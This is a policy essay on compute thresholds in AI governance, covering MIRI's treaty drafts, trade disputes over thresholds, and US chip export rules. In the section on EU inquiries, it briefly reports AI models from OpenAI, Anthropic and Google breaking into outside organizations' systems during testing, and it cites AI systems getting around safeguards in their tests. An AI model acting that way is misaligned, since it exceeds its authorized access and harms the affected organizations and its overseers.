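MIRI's researchers have written two versions of their treaty, which differ most over who governs it. The earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two of the institute's leaders. It set a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and a council of 15 states. The later version, by Scher and colleagues, kept the ceiling but replaced the council with one that starts with two states.

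| | Earlier draft | Later draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China; others may join later |
| Lasting change to the ceiling | Majority vote | Consensus of the council |
| Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | An international agency reviews them; 30 days without an answer counts as approval, unless the agency extends the period | An American and a Chinese inspector must both approve |
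| Exemptions above the ceiling | Two-thirds of the council | The technical body, with a veto for each council member |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Majority vote | Consensus of the council |
| Information about declared runs | Stays with the agency unless it finds a violation | Goes to the United States and China |
| Regular budget | All members pay, on a scale derived from the UN's | Council members pay |

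In the earlier draft, the United States and China together have two of the council's 15 votes. Even all five permanent members together could not block an exemption that the ten elected states wanted, because ten votes are exactly the two-thirds required. An annual conference, at which every member state has one vote, decides overall policy and elects the ten.

Suppose that better training methods make models at 10^24 FLOP more dangerous than anyone expected. Under either draft, the director-general can immediately lower the ceiling for 30 days. If China then objects, eight votes can keep the lower ceiling in place under the earlier draft, but under the later one the ceiling goes back up even if every other country wants it to stay down. The two council members can also raise the ceiling together, even if all other countries object.

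The consensus rule may weaken inspections too. The council approves challenge inspections, which are visits to sites where another member suspects a hidden violation. Article III of the later draft requires consensus for the council's proactive decisions. Read together, these provisions would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own site. Each could still monitor the other through satellites and intelligence agencies, as the draft encourages. A state without these capabilities would depend on what the United States and China chose to share.

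Scher and colleagues compare their two-member council to the "Board of Governors" of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That board belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the treaty's inspections, and with 35 members it is much broader than the council.

They justify the change on practical grounds, writing that the division of power "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities", that no agreement will work without both countries, and that fewer members can change the rules faster. But their proposal also requires the two countries to pay the regular budget, and it lets the council invite selected members to join its discussions without a vote.

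This may be the only kind of council the leading states would accept, but it weakens the claim that the agreement ends the double standard. The conditional treaty would share control more widely, because national safety institutes would set and revise the threshold. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, such institutes existed in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Most of these jurisdictions have few or no developers near the frontier, so their institutes could not easily change the threshold in their own favor. The proposal does not explain how the institutes would settle a disagreement, or why the United States and China would accept being outvoted.

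### Whether the leading states would accept the rules

Before President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI urged the United States and China to slow AI development. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that neither president seemed interested. They did agree to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which they decided to call "super intelligence", and to open a channel for communicating about incidents.

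The agreement contains little that could bind the United States or China. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House described the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits and did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which rules out a treaty that would put foreign inspectors in American data centers. The United States has also asked the G20, the group of the largest economies, not to govern AI.

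Other governments are more willing to regulate. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and possibly an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The text of the call on the Finnish president's website, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), mentions AI systems that had recently got around the safeguards in their tests.

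On November 9 a smaller group signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety that President Macron had organized. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) lists only six, omitting Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Neither list includes the United States or China, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

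The declaration has no compute threshold, but it applies a similar idea of fairness by making each actor responsible according to its role. Developers of the most advanced models promise to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting a model down, even during training and internal use. They promise to support independent testing only "where appropriate". OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, though Google and Meta did not, so some of the strongest American companies accepted voluntary duties that their government did not endorse.

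If the nine countries made a binding treaty among themselves with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it would cover only Mistral and perhaps Google's London laboratory, based on Epoch AI's 2025 list. It would put duties on a European follower but not on either leading state.

The signatories could instead pass market rules like the EU's, which apply to companies from the leading states without those states' consent. But such rules don't give Europeans the right to inspect a military cluster in Nevada or Inner Mongolia.

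The laws of California, New York and Illinois are the clearest cases of institutions within a leading state regulating its strongest companies, but they do not limit the federal government. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* mentions discussions in Chinese policy circles that suggest China may be considering similar measures, but considering a domestic rule is a much smaller commitment than letting American inspectors into Chinese data centers.

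## The view that thresholds discriminate against the leaders

A law can burden foreign companies without naming them if it applies only above a size that they exceed and local companies don't. American officials accused France of writing such a law several years before any AI law had a compute threshold, and the same accusation could easily be made about compute thresholds. Only a few models, all of them American, have published compute estimates above South Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Korean officials may have had good reasons for choosing that number, but a threshold meant only to spare Korean companies could have been set at about the same level.

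### American objections to AI treaties and European rules

Some American writers object to any binding AI treaty. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, an essay for the legal website Lawfare, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that the United States leads in AI and would be foolish to restrict itself. They expect governments to cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake. They also think companies and governments would refuse to give the deep access to models, data and code needed to check compliance. Other countries could then use American restraint to "catch up or potentially even race ahead".

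Rivals could race ahead of the leading states only by cheating or staying out of the treaty, and good inspections and wide membership would help prevent this. But they could catch up while obeying every rule. Under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, American developers would soon have to stop enlarging their training runs, while Chinese developers now near 10^25 could still enlarge theirs a hundredfold. Inspecting every country equally might also reveal more about the one with the most advanced laboratories.

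McBride and Thierer also believe that many countries are working together to hold back American AI. They point to the EU's digital laws, President Macron's wish for more European AI, and the offices that the EU and Britain's AI Safety Institute opened in California. None of this shows that anyone chose a rule because of whom it would affect.

The United States can refuse to sign a treaty, but an American company must obey a foreign market's laws or leave it. The American government is now in talks with the European Commission about the Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on the largest online platforms. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, recommends preparing a trade investigation in case the talks fail. ITIF accepts regulation that is neutral, proportionate and based on evidence, but objects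 when one trading partner's rules disproportionately burden the other's leading companies.

The EU's AI Act has drawn similar criticism. In comments to the US Trade Representative, the International Center for Law & Economics put the act's direct cost to major American technology firms at more than $100 million a year. That figure covers the whole act, including duties unrelated to compute. A high cost also doesn't by itself show discrimination, since a European company of the same size might pay as much.

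### France's digital services tax

The closest precedent for a dispute over compute thresholds is the 3 percent tax France introduced in July 2019 on revenue from targeted online advertising and from platforms that connect users, such as marketplaces and ride-hailing apps. A company owed the tax only if it earned at least €750 million a year from these services worldwide and €25 million in France. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation into the tax two weeks before President Macron signed the law.

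USTR's *Report on France's Digital Services Tax* (2019) lists 27 company groups likely to owe the tax. Seventeen were American and only one, the advertising company Criteo, was French. The rest included Alibaba from China and Zalando from Germany. In advertising, eight of the nine groups were American.

USTR's argument about the thresholds depended on which revenue counted toward them. The EU had earlier proposed a similar tax with the same worldwide threshold of €750 million, but it would have counted all of a company's revenue. France counted only revenue from the taxed services, which spared large French companies that offered them as a sideline. The telecommunications company Orange had revenue of €41.4 billion and sold targeted advertising, but probably not enough to owe the tax. SoLocal, a French advertising group, took in €755.8 million in 2017, including €635.8 million from the internet,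 so it would have passed the EU's worldwide threshold but not the French one. Google and Facebook, by contrast, earned most of their money from the taxed services.

Compute thresholds have the same weakness. A government could keep the threshold at 10^26 operations but move a favored developer below it by no longer counting the compute used for fine-tuning or for generating synthetic data.

USTR also had unusually good evidence of intent. French officials called the measure the "GAFA tax", after Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, and the announcement on a government website carried the four companies' logos. Finance minister Bruno Le Maire had used the hashtag #GAFA in 75 tweets by the time he presented the bill. He said the thresholds would protect start-ups, but France never gave a reason for the two amounts or for counting differently from the EU. Americans for Tax Reform, a lobby group,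 told USTR that the thresholds served as a "proxy for nationality".

In a formal finding quoted by White & Case, USTR concluded that the tax discriminated against American companies, "including due to the selection of services covered and the revenue thresholds". When USTR announced the decision, its head, Robert Lighthizer, warned of growing protectionism in the EU that "unfairly targets U.S. companies".

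The case for discrimination was weaker than the finding suggests. Ten of the 27 groups weren't American. American companies had pioneered internet advertising, as USTR noted, so almost any tax on its largest sellers would have fallen mostly on them. USTR also made the accusation and decided it, and no international court ruled on the tax. It acted under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, an American law that lets it punish foreign policies it finds discriminatory or unreasonable, if they burden American commerce.

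USTR proposed duties of up to 100 percent on French goods worth about $2.4 billion, according to Reed Smith (2019). In July 2020 it settled on 25 percent for goods worth about $1.3 billion, but suspended the duties before they took effect. The following year the two governments agreed that France could keep its tax until new international rules on taxing large companies replaced it, and the United States dropped the duties without requiring France to change its thresholds.

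### How trade law tests a neutral number

Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, too, a law can discriminate even if it uses the same words for everyone. Companies mostly sell access to AI models as a service, so the main WTO rules would be those on services. A country that has opened a service sector to foreign suppliers, without reserving the right to favor its own, must treat them at least as well as domestic suppliers. It breaks this commitment if its rules, though identical for everyone, give domestic suppliers a competitive advantage.

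The first step is to compare the burden on foreign suppliers with the burden on domestic suppliers of similar services. The WTO's Appellate Body applied this kind of comparison to a numerical threshold in a 1999 dispute over goods. Chile taxed spirits at 27 percent if they contained up to 35 percent alcohol and at 47 percent if they contained more than 39 percent. About three-quarters of Chilean production was in the lowest band, and about 95 percent of imports were in the highest. The Appellate Body ruled against Chile, even though Chilean drinks made up most of the sales in the highest band.

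The second step is to ask whether a legitimate purpose explains the difference. In 2009 the United States banned flavored cigarettes to keep young people from smoking, but it exempted menthol. The ban stopped imports of clove cigarettes, mostly from Indonesia, while most menthol cigarettes were American. In 2012 the Appellate Body accepted the purpose but ruled against the United States, because menthol attracts young smokers too. In the rules on services, a list of exceptions covers legitimate purposes, such as protecting human life. The regulating country has to prove that an exception applies and that it isn't using the exception to discriminate arbitrarily.

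| | France's tax | EU, 10^25 FLOP | South Korea, 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the line | 27 company groups | 33 models on Epoch AI's 2025 list | Three models with recent estimates |
| American share | 17 of 27 (63 percent) | 26 of 33 (79 percent) | All |
| Domestic | One group | Two models, both from Mistral | None |
| Purpose | Taxing large digital companies | Preventing large-scale harm | Managing the risks of the most advanced AI |
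| Adjustments to the number | None | Developers can contest it; the Commission can add models | Further criteria |
| Direct cost | 3 percent of French revenue from the taxed services | Testing, risk reduction, security and reporting | Risk assessment and a management plan |

At first sight, the EU's threshold looks more lopsided than the French tax, though this counts a developer once for each of its large models. A WTO panel would have to decide which models are similar enough to compare. Thousands of American companies train models far below 10^25 FLOP and don't face the extra duties. But if the panel compared only leading general-purpose models, nearly all the American ones would be above the threshold.

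The EU can defend its purpose better than France could. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) links the extra duties to dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The choice of 10^25 as the threshold is also evidence against a protectionist motive. A threshold of 10^26 would have spared Mistral and covered only American models on the 2025 list. When negotiators chose 10^25 in December 2023, all the models known to be above it were American, but Mistral released one a few months later.

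South Korea's threshold does worse on the first step. On the second, a lot depends on the criteria that go with the number.

### South Korea's threshold

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large technology companies, told the US Trade Representative in 2019 that France had set its tax thresholds "at arbitrary levels". It made a similar complaint about South Korea's draft rules of September 2025, warning that a compute threshold could burden American companies while exempting Korean and Chinese competitors. It cited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model below the threshold that it considered as capable as models above it. CCIA argued that the threshold might breach South Korea's obligations under WTO rules and its trade agreement with the United States, and wanted the government to judge models by their capabilities instead.

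The same comments described the duties as "not onerous" and in line with what companies already did voluntarily. CCIA was more worried about repeated paperwork, because the draft applied the threshold to AI systems rather than to the models inside them. A company with several products built on one model might have to assess the same risks several times.

Unlike the compute threshold, another part of the law explicitly treats foreign companies differently. A foreign company without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it passes any of several size tests, such as a million daily Korean users. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* objects that risk should trigger duties, "not where a company is based". But regulators can already reach a Korean company at its Korean address, which explains the different treatment.

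*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, the government believed no model, domestic or foreign, met its criteria for safety duties. But Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 had already been released, and Epoch AI now estimates that each took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Either the government did not rely on such estimates or it thought the models did not meet another criterion.

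The second explanation fits the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters written after the law took effect. The guide lists the compute threshold with two other criteria, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, and a model may have to meet all three.

By the government's account, the threshold burdened nobody in January. Newer models may have met the criteria since then, but the consequences for their developers would be mild. For at least the first year, the government is generally not investigating or fining companies, except after serious harm such as deaths. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and a company pays it only after ignoring an order to correct a violation.

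A complaint could still succeed in principle, because WTO law protects the opportunity to compete rather than actual sales. But it is hard to see how these duties would cause an American company to lose a Korean customer. USTR made a more direct complaint about lost business in its 2026 report on trade barriers. It accused South Korea of excluding American companies from purchases of AI infrastructure, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers*.

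### The EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The possible penalties are much larger in Europe. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and order changes. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). France's tax also took 3 percent, but only of certain revenue earned in France.

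The AI Office began by sending information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Some of these companies may have only models below 10^25 FLOP, because developers of general-purpose models of any size must publish a summary of their training data. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) mentions separate requests to developers that had not published one.

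Two American companies have since received closer attention. Over the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had broken into three organizations during testing. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both over the break-ins. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

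On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers and had not opened formal proceedings. It might do so in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The break-ins, rather than the amount of training compute, prompted these inquiries. But the threshold probably helps explain why the Commission has this power over OpenAI and Anthropic, because it usually determines which developers have to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

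The companies' best legal defense is that the AI Act exempts research and both break-ins happened during tests. This defense doesn't depend on the threshold either, and a European developer could use it too. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replied that the act regulates products on the market, so it is unclear how far it applies to unreleased models.

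Treating a similar break-in by a European or Chinese model more gently would be a sign of bias by the Commission. Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, but that case can't show whether the Commission is biased, because Google is American too. A break-in by DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be more revealing. This model is just below the threshold, so the Commission might first have to classify it as one of the most advanced models.

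The European Commission has a panel of 60 independent experts to advise on such classifications. It lists two as American and one as Chinese. Most of the others come from Europe, although all serve in a personal capacity. An American company could object that outsiders are judging it, but a European company below the threshold would face the same panel.

### When matching the burden to the risk is not enough

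Defenders of thresholds reply that a safety rule should fall on whoever creates the danger, just as a weight limit on a bridge isn't biased against the country that builds the heaviest trucks. This defense works only if the threshold separates models by danger better than it separates them by nationality. Comparing models of similar ability offers a check, though test scores are a rough substitute for danger. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are nearly equal in ability, but the EU's threshold automatically covers only GPT-5, the American model. It also covers the two 2024 models from Mistral, an EU company, although they are much weaker than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The threshold sorts these models badly, but protectionism is an unlikely explanation, because the threshold burdens the EU's own leading developer and spares a stronger Chinese competitor.

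South Korea's threshold produces a different kind of error. It covers GPT-4.5 but neither GPT-5, its more capable successor, nor DeepSeek-V4-Pro. As long as only American models exceed the threshold, any company it burdens unnecessarily will be American.

The additional Korean criteria could fix this by exempting models that pose little danger, but they may not let regulators cover a dangerous model below the threshold. Suppose Korean regulators found that a Korean or Chinese model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP was as dangerous as an American one they already regulated. The EU could extend its duties to such a model without changing its threshold. If a model must meet all the Korean criteria, including the threshold, South Korea would have to lower the threshold or leave the model exempt. If it knowingly left the model exempt, it could no longer justify treating the two models differently on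 the basis of risk.

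## The view that the burden passes to states without frontier computing

A ceiling on training works only if it covers everyone who could break it. If the United States and China stopped at 10^24 FLOP but a company in a third country bought enough chips to continue, the dangerous model would exist even though the two had given up their own projects. Scher and colleagues expect that if only those two halted, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The agreement's members would therefore have to keep chips away from places they can't inspect, and most of those places are in countries that have never trained a model near the ceiling.

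Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. The members would have to watch known data centers, follow new chips from the factory to a monitored building, and find chips that people already own. Finding existing chips is the hardest part. Satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in the data Koopmanschap and Barten cite, about 3.4 million belong to small companies and unknown owners outside China. Finding these would take sales records, building permits and informants in many countries.

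Export controls burden states without frontier computing even if none of their developers is near the threshold. Their companies wait for export licenses or don't get them, and their officials have to track purchases to enforce another state's rule. If the controls extend to finished models, these states may lose access to those models too.

This argument applies mainly to ceilings. California can enforce its reporting duties without knowing where any chips are, because a developer that wants customers there has a reason to comply.

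The United States has tried both diffusion controls and access controls. Diffusion controls limit the spread of chips, chipmaking tools or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Access controls limit who may rent chips over the internet or use a model that its developer keeps on its own machines.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, published the Biden administration's most ambitious diffusion controls in January 2025, a few days before the administration left office. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended largely on the buyer's location. BIS wanted the large clusters needed to train the most advanced models to be in countries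 with a low risk of theft or misuse. It also argued that national security required the United States to keep its lead in AI.

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compares the tiers to seats on a train.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close partners, including Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No cap |
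| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Switzerland | 49,901 H100-equivalents per country through 2027, with exceptions |
| 3 | Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Iran and Russia | License applications refused by default |

Orders of up to 1,699 H100-equivalents did not count toward a Tier 2 country's cap. A company from such a country could also apply for a separate allowance of up to about 320,000 by the end of 2027. To qualify, it had to meet strict security requirements, show that it was reducing its dependence on Chinese suppliers, and get approval from four American departments.

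American cloud companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any single Tier 2 country.

The rule also required a license to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, unless the developer had published the weights.

According to CSIS, the rule was meant to keep Tier 2 countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which it set at 10^26 FLOP. A country that put its whole standard quota into one cluster could still have passed 10^26 FLOP in about two months at typical training speeds, but it would have had no chips left for anything else. Colossus 2 could do the same run in under three days.

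CSIS also argues that the cap would have tightened over time, because 50,000 H100s are equivalent to only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. But those 13,000 chips would do the same amount of computing, so the cap would have tightened only relative to the leading states, which could keep adding chips without one.

The rule's effects would have varied widely among Tier 2 countries. Some in the Middle East and Central Asia already needed a license for every advanced chip, so a quota with easier rules for small orders would have been an improvement. Malaysia would have lost the most. CSIS cites projections that its data centers would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and the plans included Chinese tenants. ByteDance alone was expected to lease 628 megawatts. These plans are why American officials worried about Malaysia and also why the cap would have hurt it.

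Defenders of the rule could reply that few Tier 2 countries were going to build frontier models anyway. CSIS answers that "you were never going to win anyway" is very different from "you are not allowed to try." A chip quota also restricts countries that don't want to train anything large, because it counts the chips that run a hospital's or a bank's existing models along with the chips that train new ones. A compute threshold doesn't restrict the running of existing models.

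### American chip rules at the end of 2026

Nobody had to comply with the Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which left the rule's legal status unclear for a year and a half. Holland & Knight (2026) report that in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the announcement was also a rule and could not formally take effect until Congress had received it.

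Older controls stayed in force throughout. The United States first restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. A year later it began requiring a license for chip sales to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country, even if the buyer was a subsidiary elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from May 2026 confirming that this requirement still applied after the United States retreated from the Diffusion Rule.

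The current framework, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and requires companies to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Data centers anywhere also need a license for chips they will use to supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop customers from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries.

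| Buyer or user | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies, anywhere in the world | License required; for exports to China, case-by-case review of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips |
| Data centers anywhere that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | License required, except for commercial recommendation systems such as those of online shops |
| Local companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | License required |
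| Companies in those five countries with an American headquarters or parent | Exempt from the new country requirement if the seller reports the transaction |
| The government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there | No license required |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the rental threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed adjusted for numerical precision. This equals about 760 H100s, which would take over five weeks to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The threshold is therefore low enough to prevent a Chinese company from renting a frontier training cluster at a single site, and it also applies to sites networked to work as one.

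The new rule is narrower than the Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip exports to most of the world. But it is in force, and it explicitly distinguishes between companies by nationality, which no compute threshold in law does. An American cloud company in the Malaysian state of Johor can buy chips without the license that its Malaysian competitor needs, even if both would use them for the same work.

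Malaysia's experience also shows that host states help enforce American rules. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to follow the American rules. The government planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington had officially explained the requirements, Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026) reported. Johari complained that Malaysian authorities lacked the customer records they would need and asked the United States for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

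Malaysia can't ignore evasion of the rule, because BIS has warned that countries that tolerate it may face import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower status in the American export system. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). A few days later, he sent two ministers to meet chipmakers because tens of thousands of jobs could be affected, the newspaper reported in *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026).

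American officials have reason to be suspicious, since China has recorded far more servers arriving from Malaysia than Malaysia has recorded sending to China. Still, Malaysia is doing customs work and risking investment for a policy it had no part in making.

### How the treaty drafts treat outsiders

The nonproliferation measures in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues mainly target countries that don't join. Article I allows only members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. It denies such chips to everyone else "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth."

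Suppose Kenya's weather service wanted 64 H100s to improve its forecasts. If Kenya stayed out of the treaty, members would refuse to sell it the chips. If Kenya joined, the weather service could have them but would have to keep them in a monitored facility, because 64 is above the limit of 16. Kenya would also have no vote on the council that could change that limit. These restrictions would apply even though Kenya had no plan to train a large model.

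Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once they understand the risks. Members could encourage them by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If a country refused and tried to build superintelligence, members could move from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting the project. The draft presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, so claiming a harmless purpose would not exempt a developer.

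In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a clearer bargain for countries, called the Secure Chips Agreement. An international agency would set safety and security standards and check whether each country followed them. A country could import large numbers of the most advanced AI chips only once it complied. Belfield estimates that fewer than one in 400,000 chips are this advanced, so the controls would not affect phones, cars or ordinary computers.

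Only a few exporters would have to take part at first, because the key chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Buyers can't easily prepare for a ban by stockpiling, since chips go out of date within a few years. This gives the exporters a lot of power over everyone else. Belfield concedes that critics may see the same unfair divide as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as importers that might resent it.

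#### Whether enforcement requires denying chips

Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison suggests that not all drafters consider export controls essential. Of the eight proposals, three include export controls on AI chips, and only one, by Scher and colleagues, would also restrict outsiders' access to cloud computing. Tracking is much more common, as seven proposals include a registry of chip locations and six include tracking chips through production.

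The count is weak evidence that a treaty could manage without export controls. Several of the proposals mainly cover how members could check on each other, so their authors may have postponed the question of non-members. Koopmanschap and Barten include a presumption against any transfer of chips outside the system they think would be technically sufficient. They also set aside questions of sovereignty and commercial cost, which are the main objections of countries outside it.

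Enforcement requires monitoring every large cluster, and refusing to sell chips is only one way to achieve that. Suppose Brazil declined to join a treaty, but a data center in São Paulo accepted cameras, inspectors and chips that its suppliers could switch off remotely. The members would know as much about that site as about one in a member state such as Canada. However, a government outside the treaty could expel the inspectors and keep the chips. The members would have to decide how far they trusted Brazil unless the remote switch worked reliably, which would reduce this danger.

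Any worldwide ceiling imposes some of this burden, through tracking, inspections and the loss of privacy for owners of large clusters. Denying chips to a whole country because its government hasn't signed goes further. It pressures the government to join, but the people it harms may be running a hospital or a weather service.

### Limits on access to models

A country without large clusters can use models trained elsewhere by downloading published weights or paying to use a model that runs on the developer's machines. In both cases, foreign companies and governments decide what is available.

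The Diffusion Rule's exemption for published weights would have given Tier 2 countries a reason to rely on open models. CSIS expected this to benefit China, which supplies the most such models, and that would have defeated part of the rule's purpose. The November 2026 rule drops the export category for closed weights, according to Morrison Foerster. The main American controls on AI exports therefore apply to chips again.

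Developers also restrict access themselves. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by businesses from China and other countries where it doesn't offer its models, even if those companies operated elsewhere. A developer can also release a strong model first to selected customers at home. This may be justified on safety grounds, for example if the model can find security flaws that software companies need time to repair. But a bank in Nairobi uses much of the same software as a bank in New York. If only the New York bank has the model, it can look for its weaknesses first, but both banks will face the same attackers once others build a similar tool.

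Open models reduce this dependence, and several Chinese companies publish models that come close to the leading American ones. But the companies could stop publishing them, or Beijing could forbid it. Followers would keep the weights they had already downloaded, but they would need someone else to supply either the next model or the chips to train their own.

### China as a leader and as a target

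China is the second AI power in most treaty proposals and the main target of American chip controls. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, China would join the United States in governing the agreement and help deny chips to outsiders. Current American law requires Chinese companies to get permission to buy advanced American chips, even for a subsidiary abroad.

American policy on China's access to computing power has both loosened and tightened. In January 2026 the United States relaxed its position on the H200 and similar chips by agreeing to consider license applications individually, as BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may be no more than half of what American customers receive, the sales must not cause shortages in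 the United States, and the buyer must screen remote users. Ten months later the remote access rule closed off a different source of computing power.

Belfield thinks China would probably be left out of the agency that sets the standards for the Secure Chips Agreement, because of its general rivalry with the United States, its objections to the chip controls, and American fears of espionage. He responds to the charge that his proposal is antagonistic by arguing that the existing controls offer China no way out, while his agreement would let it earn access to chips through verified assurances. The relaxation of the controls in January 2026 narrowed this contrast, but there is still no standard China can meet that would entitle it to the chips.

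The problem is harder if China joins the treaty. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, China could own AI chips under supervision as a member, but that permission would not oblige Nvidia to sell them. If the American controls continued, Alibaba and DeepSeek, like their American competitors, would have to stop training at their current scale, and they would still have fewer chips to run their existing models. China would then carry the burdens of both a leader and an outsider. Its negotiators would have good reason to demand an end to the controls in return for accepting a ceiling.

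The United States might refuse a bargain even if inspections worked perfectly. BIS justifies its November rule by citing the danger that China will use chips to train and run models for weapons, spying and cyberattacks. An inspector who checks that nobody is training above 10^24 FLOP can't rule out that the Chinese military is running an existing model on the same machines. Any bargain would have to settle what the chips may be used for as well as how much training is allowed on them.

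### What the followers ask for

China presents itself as an advocate for countries with less computing power. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for international cooperation on computing infrastructure and for help giving developing countries real access to AI. When Premier Li Qiang introduced the plan in Shanghai, he warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. This position suits China commercially because countries that can't buy American chips or models may buy Chinese ones. The position would also be hard to reconcile with a treaty under which China helped decide who could have chips.

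India made a similar case before China published its plan. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi argued that governing AI includes making it available to everyone, especially in the Global South, where computing power, skilled people, data and money are scarcest. India has more at stake than most followers because it has a large software industry, and the Diffusion Rule would have put it in the middle tier.

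The Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries at the United Nations, made the general complaint in Havana in September 2023, when it rejected technological monopolies and other practices that hold back developing countries' technological progress.

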